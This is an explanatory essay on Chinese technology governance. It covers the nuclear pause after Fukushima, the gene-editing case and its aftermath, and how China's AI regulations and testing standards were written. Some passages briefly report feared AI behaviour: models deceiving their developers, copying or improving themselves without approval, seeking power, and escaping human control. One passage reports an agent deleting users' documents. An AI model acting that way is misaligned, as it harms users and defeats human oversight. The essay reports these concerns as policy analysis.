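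He Zuoxiu, a theoretical physicist and academician who had worked on China's nuclear weapons, was much more critical. In 2013 he used the record of past accidents around the world to argue that a nuclear disaster in China was highly probable by 2030. On this reasoning, three major accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) would mean a rate of one in 5,000. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors running for 20 years, or 2,000 reactor-years, would have roughly a one in three chance of a major accident. Counting each of the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima as a separate accident raises the chance to just under one in two.

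This reasoning is weak because it judges new designs by the record of old ones, much as Song applied a past birth rate to the next century. He Zuoxiu's opponents, who included other academicians, made this point. They also noted that many French and American reactors stand beside inland rivers. He Zuoxiu replied, in effect, that China's rivers were more crowded and its safety culture was weaker. In 2015 he called plans for inland plants "insane".

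The government's position on inland plants was close to his, but that doesn't prove he caused it. Local people objected too. In 2011 four retired officials from Wangjiang, a county in Anhui province, petitioned against a plant at Pengze, across the Yangtze in Jiangxi, and accused its developers of understating the nearby population. The county government then took up their complaint. An accident on the Yangtze could contaminate drinking water for tens of millions of people, which politicians could fear without knowing any physics. More than a decade after the pause, the government had not approved any inland plant.

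Most of the law came after Fukushima. In 2011 the regulator worked mainly under State Council regulations from 1986 and a 2003 law on radioactive pollution. The legislature passed the Nuclear Safety Law in September 2017. The law makes operators chiefly responsible for safety, requires them and the authorities to publish safety information, and obliges them to consult the public on matters that affect it. The legislature did not pass a general Atomic Energy Law, which officials had started drafting in the 1980s, until 2025. Lawyers made the arrangements more permanent and gave the public some rights to be consulted, but they played little part in the decision to stop.

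The Fukushima case is good evidence against the idea that engineers only build, but much weaker evidence that engineering made the leaders cautious. Frightened shoppers in Chinese cities were buying up iodised salt in the mistaken belief that it would protect them from radiation, and governments with few engineers were also reviewing their reactors. Training may have mattered more in the later response, when officials tested specific kinds of failure and then set technical conditions for restarting. A different government might have relied on reassurance or given up nuclear power.

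### He Jiankui and the gene-edited twins

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had studied physics in China and biophysics in the United States, and he wasn't a medical doctor. He had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but fertility clinics already had a safe way to prevent him from passing it on. The girls faced the risk of unintended genetic changes, which they could pass to their own children, for very little medical benefit.

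Other Chinese scientists reacted faster than the state. Within about a day, 122 of them had signed an open letter in which they called the experiment "crazy". They said it had opened Pandora's box and would damage the reputation of Chinese science, and they asked the authorities to investigate and to legislate quickly. Most had the same kind of training as He Jiankui, and many worked in closely related fields. Their letter is unusually clear evidence that technical experts can demand limits on their own technology, although they also had a professional interest in distancing themselves from him.

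The government soon suspended his work. Investigators in Guangdong province reported in January 2019 that he had raised the money himself, deliberately avoided supervision and used a forged ethics approval. The institutions that should have caught him failed to, and some of the scientists he had consulted in China and abroad had kept quiet.

China already had rules against what he had done. Health ministry standards from 2003 barred clinics from manipulating the genes of human embryos for reproduction, and ethical guidelines from the same year barred researchers from implanting the embryos they experimented on. But these were ministry documents with weak penalties. The related regulations on fertility treatment allowed fines of up to 30,000 yuan, around $4,000. No criminal offence covered implanting an edited embryo in a woman.

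Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally, an offence normally associated with quack doctors. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. Three years was the most the court could impose without finding that he had seriously damaged somebody's health, which would have been hard to prove because the infants appeared healthy.

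Illegal medical practice was an awkward charge because, although He Jiankui had no medical licence, a licensed doctor who did the same thing might have escaped it. Legal scholars also disagreed about whether editing an embryo counts as medical practice at all. People are supposed to be able to know in advance what criminal law forbids, and a court that stretches an old offence to cover a new technology weakens that protection, even if hardly anyone sympathises with the defendant.

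The legislature and the ministries then filled the gap:

| Measure | Adopted | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, Article 1009 | May 2020 | Medical and research work on human genes and embryos must obey the law, must not endanger health and must not violate ethics |
| Biosecurity Law | October 2020 | Divides biotechnology research by risk, and lets only registered organisations in China do the medium- and high-risk kinds |
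| Criminal Law, Article 336-1 | December 2020 | Makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with up to three years in prison, or three to seven in especially serious cases |
| Measures for ethics review of science and technology | 2023 | Require institutions doing sensitive research to set up ethics committees, and add a second review by outside experts for the riskiest work |
| Ethical guidelines for human genome editing research | 2024 | Rule out clinical use of edited embryos, eggs and sperm under current conditions |

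Jurists did a lot more on gene editing than in the nuclear case. They had to decide which act to forbid, and chose implanting edited embryos rather than editing them. Laboratories can therefore still edit embryos for research if they follow the ethics rules and don't let the embryos develop beyond 14 days. This suited scientists who wanted to outlaw the birth of gene-edited babies without losing a useful research method. Bioethicists, many of them trained in philosophy, also had a role. In 2019 Lei Ruipeng, Qiu Renzong and two colleagues argued in *Nature* that China should overhaul its ethics system, with better national oversight and more training.

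He Jiankui was only one cause of the new laws. The legislature was already drafting the Civil Code when he made his announcement, and Covid-19 added pressure to pass the Biosecurity Law. The new criminal offence is the measure most clearly connected to him. It is surprisingly mild, since the maximum sentence in an ordinary case is the same three years he received under the old law.

### What three cases can prove

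The 2011 pause shows that a government full of engineers can stop building, and the 2018 letter shows that scientists can ask for stricter laws. These cases disprove any claim that engineers and scientists always resist limits on technology, but they do not show whether engineers usually accept more risk than other leaders. Answering that would require many comparable decisions, including some by leaders with other training who faced the same danger in the same period.

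These three decisions are also far from a random sample. They are famous because something went badly wrong or because a colourful scientist was involved. Books are rarely written about an official with an engineering degree who quietly rejects a risky project, or a minister who ignores a physicist's advice. Relying on famous cases probably makes scientists seem more influential, and their mistakes more dramatic, than they usually are.

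The one-child policy is a better test of whether advisers can push leaders into something drastic, because the other two cases began with a shock that would have forced almost any government to respond. But the evidence about it is the most disputed. The party has not fully opened the relevant archives, so historians rely heavily on people such as Liang, Tian and Yi, who all had a stake in the argument.

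People's fields of study are a poor guide to which side they took. Social scientists disagreed about the one-child limit, physicists and engineers disagreed about inland reactors, and biologists condemned an experiment by a man in their own field. Their jobs are a somewhat better guide. Li Ganjie, who was responsible for preventing accidents, worried about them, while the companies that built nuclear plants wanted to go ahead. But this pattern comes from only a handful of people, some of whom may have chosen their jobs because they already thought that way.

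The time between the decision or event and the relevant national law fell from 21 years for birth limits to about six for nuclear safety and two for gene editing. This doesn't necessarily mean that lawyers were gaining influence over technology, because China had hardly any legislation of any kind in 1980, and adding one article to the Criminal Law is much quicker than writing a statute for a whole industry. In all three cases, the party or the government acted first and the legislature wrote the statute later.

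## Who wrote China's AI rules

With AI, as with births, reactors and gene editing, Chinese agencies acted before the legislature. This time the drafting is recent and some of the people involved have talked about it, so researchers can trace particular provisions back to whoever proposed them. The CAC led on the four main sets of binding rules:

| Rules on | Draft | Final text | In force | What they cover |
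|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | March 2022 | News feeds, trending lists, personalised prices, work schedules |
| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | November 2022 | January 2023 | Text, images, sound and video that AI makes or alters |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | Chatbots and similar services open to the public |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden marks on AI content |

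### The policy funnel

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, describes the rulemaking process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is a real-world event, such as the arrival of a popular new app. In the second, Xi's priorities and party ideology determine whether officials see the event as a problem, and what kind. In the third, the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about what to do. In the fourth, party and state agencies turn some of these ideas into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

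Sheehan doubts that Xi has managed the AI rules himself. State media often credit Xi with directing policy on other subjects, but they have not done so for the AI rules. The rules also contain more compromises than policies he has controlled closely, such as zero-Covid. This evidence is indirect but consistent with what Sheehan found when he traced individual provisions.

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how the CAC drafts regulations. The agency has over a dozen bureaus, and one of them leads on each regulation. Because the agency knows a lot about policing content and less about AI or the finer points of law, it may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it. The lead bureau sends its text to the other bureaus, then to other ministries, and then publishes it for comment. The ministries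 see the revised version before it becomes final.

Ministries that co-sign a regulation can add provisions they want. The market regulator, which was then pursuing China's big technology companies for monopolistic behaviour, signed the final rules on recommendation algorithms but not the draft. The final rules also had a new ban on using algorithms for unfair competition, which Sheehan thinks the market regulator probably requested.

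### A news app without an editor

In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its readers values. Toutiao, which used an algorithm to give people more of what they liked, had become the most popular news app in China. Later that month the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, replied in an editorial that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

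In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms three days in a row. In April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised in public. Some of the complaints were reasonable, since Toutiao had carried misleading medical advertisements and a lot of lewd material. But Sheehan thinks the party objected mainly to losing control of what people read. It had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but software was now selecting the stories.

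The CAC then brought in technical experts. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a committee on AI and online content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its members wrote technical requirements for news recommendation systems, drafted a pledge for companies to sign and collected examples of deepfake software. They helped the CAC understand a problem that the party had already defined.

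By December 2020 the CAC had persuaded the party leadership to take up the subject. A Central Committee document on legal priorities for the next five years named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The regulation that followed requires platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to intervene manually in lists of trending topics. It also gives users some real rights, such as the right to switch recommendations off.

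Its most lasting invention was the algorithm registry. Companies must give the CAC details of any algorithm that could influence public opinion, including the data used to train it and a security assessment. Liu Deliang, a legal academic, had called for such a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the drafting, another expert pointed to New York City's new directory, which covered algorithms used by the city's own agencies, whereas China's registry covers only those used by companies.

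### Delivery riders and Article 20

Article 20 of the same regulation requires companies that use algorithms to schedule work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve how their software assigns orders and sets hours.

China had about six million food-delivery riders in 2020, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms set each rider's route, deadline and pay, and competition between the companies kept shortening the deadlines. Sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had been surveying riders for years. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their work in a long article, "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It described riders running red lights to avoid being late, and one who died when a bus hit him.

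The article went viral. In response, Ele.me let customers choose to wait five more minutes and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time, but many commentators thought this just shifted the burden to customers. In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms. Later that month the market regulator, the CAC and five other agencies told the platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a moderate one. The CAC then included protections for delivery workers in its August 2021 draft, and these became Article 20 in December.

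The final text came 15 months after the article in the magazine *Renwu*. Advisers who worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the article and the public outcry had prompted the provision. He thinks the CAC is unusually sensitive to outcry because its job includes monitoring what people say online.

Engineers were involved mostly at the end, when they had to rewrite the software. A manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that this became a top priority, and Meituan says it now calculates four delivery times and gives the rider the longest. It's less clear whether the riders' lives improved. Riders had little direct influence, as police often detained those who led strikes, and the government was far more willing to listen to sociologists who studied riders than to riders who organised.

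### How Tencent renamed the deepfake

In February 2019 a user known as "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from an old television drama in which he had replaced one actress's face with another's. It spread quickly and caused an argument about consent and copyright. Within two months, legislators had added a ban on faking people's likenesses to the draft Civil Code. When a face-swapping app called Zao became a hit that August, the CAC followed with rules on online video that required labels on faked footage. The rules were rushed and vague, so the agency started work on better ones.

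Tencent, which owns WeChat as well as film and games businesses, had good reason to worry about how deepfakes would be regulated. In May 2020 its research institute argued in a report that "deepfake" was an unscientific name that stigmatised a useful technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead and advised governments not to rush into regulation. The term had never appeared in state media before then, but in January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of its draft rules.

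Sheehan could not establish how the term got there, and thinks Tencent's success may have backfired. Its report described many uses of AI besides face-swapping, and the regulation covered nearly all of them, including text generation. The CAC may have wanted broad rules anyway, but Tencent's report made a broad definition easier to write.

### Chatbots that had to tell the truth

The CAC finished the deep synthesis rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules technically covered chatbots, but officials had written them with fake videos in mind. In April 2023 the agency published new draft rules for generative AI, which required both training data and the text a model produced to be "true and accurate". No developer could guarantee that, since chatbots produce false statements and are trained on billions of web pages that nobody has checked.

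Scholars and companies objected in public, and the final version in July was much less strict. It called for developers to take effective measures to make their output more accurate, and it exempted models not offered to the public. Seven agencies signed it, including the planning commission and the science ministry, which both want China to lead in AI. It's hard to tell how much of the change came from these agencies and how much from the outside critics. The CAC relaxed requirements that were technically impossible to meet, but it kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values".

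The 2025 labelling rules built on a duty in the deep synthesis rules. A 2023 technical standard covered watermarks, and the 2024 draft added duties for platforms that distribute AI content, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Since September 2025, makers of AI content have had to put visible or hidden marks on it. Platforms have to check for the hidden marks and, if they find none but detect other traces of AI, warn viewers that the content may be synthetic.

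### Turning a regulation into a test

Chinese AI regulations state duties in broad terms and leave the measurements to technical standards. *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) describes layers ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The labelling regulation, for example, requires a visible label, and the accompanying standard specifies its size. For an image, the height of the label's text must be at least 5 percent of the length of the image's shortest side. Lawyers can write the regulations, but writing the standards requires people who understand the product.

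For generative AI, the measurements come from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Companies and research institutes take part in its working groups, and the CAC guides its work. In October 2023 it published draft requirements for testing models before release. Less than 4 percent of a training dataset could be objectionable, Sheehan reports, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The final version of February 2024 kept these limits:

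| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A source of training data | – | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky prompts | 1,000 prompts | At least 90% acceptable |
| Prompts the model should refuse | 300 prompts | Refuses at least 95% |
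| Prompts the model should answer | 300 prompts | Refuses no more than 5% |

The test in the last row is there because a company could pass the other tests of answers with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything sensitive. The standard therefore also requires the chatbot to answer ordinary questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and to answer them acceptably.

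The sampling method for checking training data is quite good. It allows up to 160 objectionable items in a random sample of 4,000. A large dataset that is 5 percent objectionable will yield about 200 and almost certainly fail, while one that is 3 percent objectionable will almost certainly pass.

The test of answers has a more serious weakness, because it counts all unacceptable answers equally. A model can give 100 of them out of 1,000 and pass, whether they contain mild insults or working instructions for a nerve agent. Counting them equally makes some sense for censorship, where the government cares about the general tone of millions of conversations, but much less for technology risk, where a single answer could do enormous damage.

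The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. The first group covers violations of core socialist values, such as calls to overthrow the state, and others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. TC260 also told developers to pay attention to long-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these. It gave such dangers more attention in its later AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes growing concern in the framework about loss of control.

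TC260's requirements were formally voluntary, and the registry was supposed to be only a filing system. In practice, regulators withheld registration from generative AI services until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough. This made the registry something close to a licence, and TC260's numbers came to matter to every company that wanted to launch a chatbot.

### The national AI law that keeps receding

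Legal scholars have had more freedom in proposing an AI law, which China does not yet have. In June 2023 the State Council announced plans for a draft, and that August a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It centered on a "negative list" of things developers would need a permit to do. They could do most other things after registering. The group also proposed a single national office for AI.

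A rival group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law published its own draft in March 2024. The draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, would make developers, providers or users liable for misuse in various situations and would let developers use copyrighted works for training in most cases. Sheehan counts Zhang among the most notable scholars in China's debates on AI governance, though he does not trace any clause of the existing rules to her.

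Zhang's group left out a permit list and reserved its strictest duties for "critical AI", a category highlighted in the summary of AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). The category covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives or freedom, and very large general-purpose models. Including these models is important for technology risk because the duties would apply to a powerful model before anyone had used it dangerously.

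In April 2026 a third group, at Nanjing University, proposed a "basic law" of 13 pages; the other two drafts each run to about 30. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises the Nanjing draft's two tiers. The draft would ban uses such as large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Its high-risk tier includes AI in courts, hospitals, schools, banks and hiring, along with systems whose capacity for automated decisions or mass dissemination might cause systemic harm. Chen Kun, the lead author, wants separate laws on risk and innovation to supply the details.

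Official enthusiasm has been weaker. This is how the law has fared in the annual plans:

| Plan | What it says about AI |
|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 and 2024 | Prepare a draft AI Law for the legislature |
| State Council, 2025 | Advance legislation for the "sound development" of AI, with no named law |
| Legislature, 2025 | Relevant departments to research and draft AI legislation, for review "as appropriate" |
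| Legislature, 2026 | AI among the preparatory projects, again for review as circumstances allow |
| State Council, 2026 | Speed up comprehensive AI legislation |

Zhang argued in *Legal Daily* that the new wording of 2025 did not make the law less important or urgent, and that the government wanted a coordinated set of laws on data, algorithms and applications. Geopolitechs' *China’s AI Law* (2025), which quotes her at length, points out that other laws have been dropped from annual plans and passed later. She may be right, but she has drafted a law that she hopes the government will adopt, so she has reason to interpret the change favorably.

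The NPC Standing Committee's *2026 NPCSC Legislative Plan* (2026) shows how low a priority an AI law has been. It lists 34 bills for review during the year and places AI in a third group, in the same clause as taxation, support for agriculture and online bullying. The legislature did pass a law on Antarctic activities in November, according to People's Daily. The State Council sounded keener on AI legislation. In May, MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that it had promised to accelerate a comprehensive law, but no official draft has appeared.

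Resistance has also come from outside engineering and business. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. In the same month an official in the legislature's legal commission indicated a preference for a tailored approach, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026). In an interview carried by China Daily, the jurists Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin also favoured rules for particular sectors first and a single law once conditions allowed. Zhi works at the academy whose researchers wrote the first model law, so the legal scholars there don't all agree.

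The legislature has added one article on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 of the amended law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure while strengthening ethics, risk monitoring and supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the article creates no detailed duties for companies but gives agencies a statutory basis for further rules. Its main effect may therefore be to strengthen the position of the agencies that were already writing AI rules.

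### Companions, ethics committees and a lobster

In April 2026 the CAC and four other bodies finished a regulation on AI companions, which took effect on July 15. As with the chatbot rules, they softened the draft, narrowing it to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. They also dropped a requirement that a human take over the conversation if a user seemed suicidal, and instead asked companies to take "necessary" measures and contact a guardian or emergency contact. But they made the rules for minors stricter, banning companies from offering them virtual partners or relatives.

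The industry ministry led nine other institutions in issuing a separate measure the same month. It requires universities, institutes and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before they begin, and sends some high-risk projects to a second panel of experts. The drafters removed a phrase that would have let institutions skip the committee if they lacked the means. The measure's effect will depend largely on how strict the reviewers are. CAICT and another standards institute are writing guidance for them.

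The biggest surprise of the year was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It can control a user's computer, run commands and send messages. By mid-March there were about 85,000 active copies in China, compared with 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026). Users called running the agent "raising lobsters", after its logo, and hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters to have engineers install it. Some users complained that it had deleted documents or failed to follow instructions.

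Technical responders were the first officials to act. On February 5 a cybersecurity response team for industry warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw could let attackers in, according to NTD's *China's OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown*. NTD is a broadcaster hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, but it has no obvious reason to invent the date of a security notice. On March 10 China's national computer emergency team warned that weak default settings could let an attacker take full control of the system (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*).

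Within days, government agencies and state companies were told not to install OpenClaw on office computers, and the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. In April TC260 published a 90-page report on agents in general, which identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. In early May the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that describes 19 possible uses for agents and encourages safe deployment.

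Law played very little part in this. Technicians identified the danger, other officials restricted the software where the state could give orders, and three agencies then wrote a policy that was largely about expanding the use of agents. Throughout this period, city governments offered OpenClaw ventures free computing credits and cash rewards. The episode is a good example of technical experts influencing policy, but they warned about hackers and leaks, which cybersecurity teams look for every day, so it is weak evidence of how they would handle a danger they had never seen before.

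The emergency team also belongs to the CAC's system, according to Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). So the regulator that wants platforms to spread positive energy also oversees engineers who study software flaws.

### Who had the last word

The CAC decided most of the final wording, within limits set by the party leadership and after bargaining with the ministries that signed. Outsiders seem to have changed its rules mainly where the party had no strong view, such as what to call deepfakes or how accurate a chatbot could be. There is no sign that anyone persuaded the CAC to drop a political requirement.

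The CAC also does not control everything that matters for AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that neither China nor the United States has a single institution with both the ability to evaluate models and authority over national security. The CAC could more easily keep a chatbot off the market for its political answers than judge whether the model could design a pathogen.

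Sheehan ranks information control as the first goal of China's AI rules, and enforcement mostly supports this ranking. By September 2026 a national campaign against AI misuse had removed 5.61 million pieces of content and penalised more than 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, impersonation and material harmful to children, so the total is not a count of censored political speech. The CAC's response to the legislature's 2026 plan is a clearer sign of its priorities. The plan put online bullying and AI in the same list of preparatory projects. The CAC published a draft law on bullying in July, as AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) reports, but it has published no AI law.

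The careers of the CAC's leaders seem to explain this. Its first head, Lu Wei, came from the state news agency and Beijing's propaganda department. His successor, Xu Lin, had run propaganda in Shanghai, and Zhuang Rongwen doubled as a deputy propaganda chief. Lower-ranking officials did not always make up for their leaders' lack of technical experience. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheehan cites, when ByteDance's staff came to explain their algorithms, CAC officials understood so little that the staff had to use metaphors.

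But the CAC's job is to police online content, and it would probably put content first even if a physicist ran it. The AI rules allow two rough comparisons that help separate the effect of officials' training from the effect of their agency's job, and neither strongly supports an explanation based on training.

Comparing two bureaus inside the CAC does not suggest that technical staff write more realistic rules. The legal bureau seems to have drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, and the cybersecurity bureau the draft on generative AI. Sheehan infers this partly from which bureau collected the public's comments. The cybersecurity bureau's draft was less workable, since it required chatbots to be "true and accurate". The comparison is limited, though, because a bureau's name is only a rough guide to what its staff studied, and officials were in a hurry after ChatGPT.

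Officials outside the propaganda system evidently also try to protect the party's authority. The industry ministry deals mostly with manufacturers and telecoms companies, but its draft ethics measure asked reviewers to confirm that AI would not endanger human life or undermine the party-led social order, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

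The CAC, under a leader with a career in party and propaganda posts, demanded that chatbots give acceptable answers. Technical experts worked out how to measure this, and TC260's standard requires 90 percent of a chatbot's answers to be acceptable. That pass mark fits Wang's claim that engineers treat social issues as math exercises, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears because the technical experts did not make the original demand.

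Officials' concerns have also changed faster than their educational backgrounds could have. In August 2024 Zhuang gave leaks of personal information, false information and intellectual property violations as examples of AI misuse. In September 2026 AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

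## How Chinese scientists brought AI safety to the leadership

Some Chinese scientists were writing about AI escaping human control years before the CAC mentioned it. In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued in the magazine of China's computer society that researchers shouldn't try to build "strong AI" even if it were possible. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the city government, published AI principles with several universities and companies. One principle encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

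Some of China's elite scientists began to voice concern around 2020, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Gao Wen, who ran a major AI laboratory and was a dean at Peking University, was an early example. In 2021 he and several colleagues published a paper on the dangers of human-level AI in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal. They worried about models that nobody could interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines that might become conscious and stop obeying people. Gao already had access to the leadership, having lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018.

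### Five advisers

The same few names come up in most accounts of AI safety in China. These are five of the most important:

| Person | Training | Main post |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Doctorates in physics (Harvard) and computer science (Illinois) | Dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Doctorate in electrical engineering (George Washington University) | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research |
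| Yi Zeng | Doctorate in computer science (Beijing University of Technology) | Head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |
| Zhou Bowen | Doctorate in electrical engineering (University of Colorado) | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Xue Lan | First degree in engineering, doctorate in engineering and public policy (Carnegie Mellon) | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance |

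Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 2000 and moved from the United States to Tsinghua in 2004. In June 2025 he warned of "existential risks" once AI models begin to deceive people. He owes his access to the leadership mostly to his prestige. In June 2024 Xi replied to a letter from him, praising his teaching and research without mentioning safety, and state media published the reply.

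Zhang knows the industry better than the others do. He ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and was later president of the search company Baidu. In 2023 he and Zeng signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The next year Zhang, Yao and Xue wrote an article for *Science* with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. They called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Zhang works mainly through his contacts in companies and the international meetings he helps to convene.

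Zeng makes the starkest public statements of the five. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him telling the UN Security Council that there is a risk of AI causing human extinction in both the short and the long term. MIRI, an American research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, collects the Chinese statements that help its case, so its list is a poor guide to how common such views are. Zeng led the drafting of the 2019 Beijing principles and has served on national and UN expert panels. He also ran the 2021 survey in which most respondents expected strong AI to endanger humanity.

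Zhou thinks AI capability and safety should advance together, along the 45-degree line of a graph with one on each axis, and that capability has so far run well ahead. He has the least need to seek out officials, because the state backs his laboratory. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account by four China specialists (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), reports that he talked at the 2026 World AI Conference about the engineering problem of testing AI models and agents at every stage of development.

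Xue, who studies policy, is the closest of the five to an official adviser. He is a State Council counsellor, and from 2019 he chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. He favours "agile" governance, in which regulators revise rules often as the technology changes.

None of the five is a lawyer, and all have some background in science or engineering. But four earned doctorates in the United States, and most have co-signed statements with Western researchers. They could have learned to worry about extreme AI risk from Western colleagues rather than from their technical training. Zeng earned his doctorate in Beijing, so an American degree isn't necessary to develop this concern, but he also has many foreign contacts.

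### How advice reaches the top

According to ChinaTalk, the most prestigious channel is the Politburo study session, a two-hour meeting on a subject the general secretary considers a priority. Usually an outside expert lectures, then Xi makes closing remarks, which state media summarise. Party staff review the lecture in advance, so it is unlikely to surprise anyone.

On April 25, 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since Gao's in 2018. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, an academician at Xi'an Jiaotong University who works on computer vision. Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), gives Xi's remarks but not Zheng's. Xi mainly wanted China to lead in AI, make better chips and software of its own, and use AI in industry and research. He also called for new laws and monitoring of AI's risks.

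Three months later, at the 2025 World AI Conference, Zheng warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improved itself. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, reported the warning in its *Special Edition* on the conference. Zheng may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, but nobody outside the meeting can check. Xi did not mention self-improving AI in his published remarks.

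The other channels inside the government are mostly written. The premier appoints State Council counsellors, who can send him proposals directly. Academicians can submit reports through their academies, which also carry out studies that ministries request. If a senior leader likes a report, he writes a comment on it, which can oblige a ministry to act. The reports and comments are usually secret, so it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a report changed a leader's mind or was ignored.

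Expert committees publish their work, so their influence is easier to trace. In September 2021 Xue's committee issued ethical norms stating that people must be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control. Xi's government used almost the same phrase about human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In July 2026 Xi said that countries should ensure "that AI is always under human control". Officials probably took the wording from the committee, or from documents based on its work.

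The idea behind the wording may not have come from the committee, though. Xi had already said, after Gao's lecture in 2018, that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies also notes, in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference, that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology.

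International dialogues give scientists another way to reach the leadership. Experts and former officials from China and Western countries meet through more than a dozen informal channels, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a New York magazine article. The best known is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao and Zhang convene with Bengio and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Beijing in March 2024, its participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, deceiving their developers and helping to make weapons of mass destruction. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025, and around the same time Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials, according to Concordia AI.

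These meetings probably help Chinese scientists at home as well as abroad. A ministry can more easily dismiss a professor who warns alone that AI might escape control than one backed by a Nobel laureate and a joint statement. Officials also learn what foreign experts fear without having to negotiate or promise anything.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

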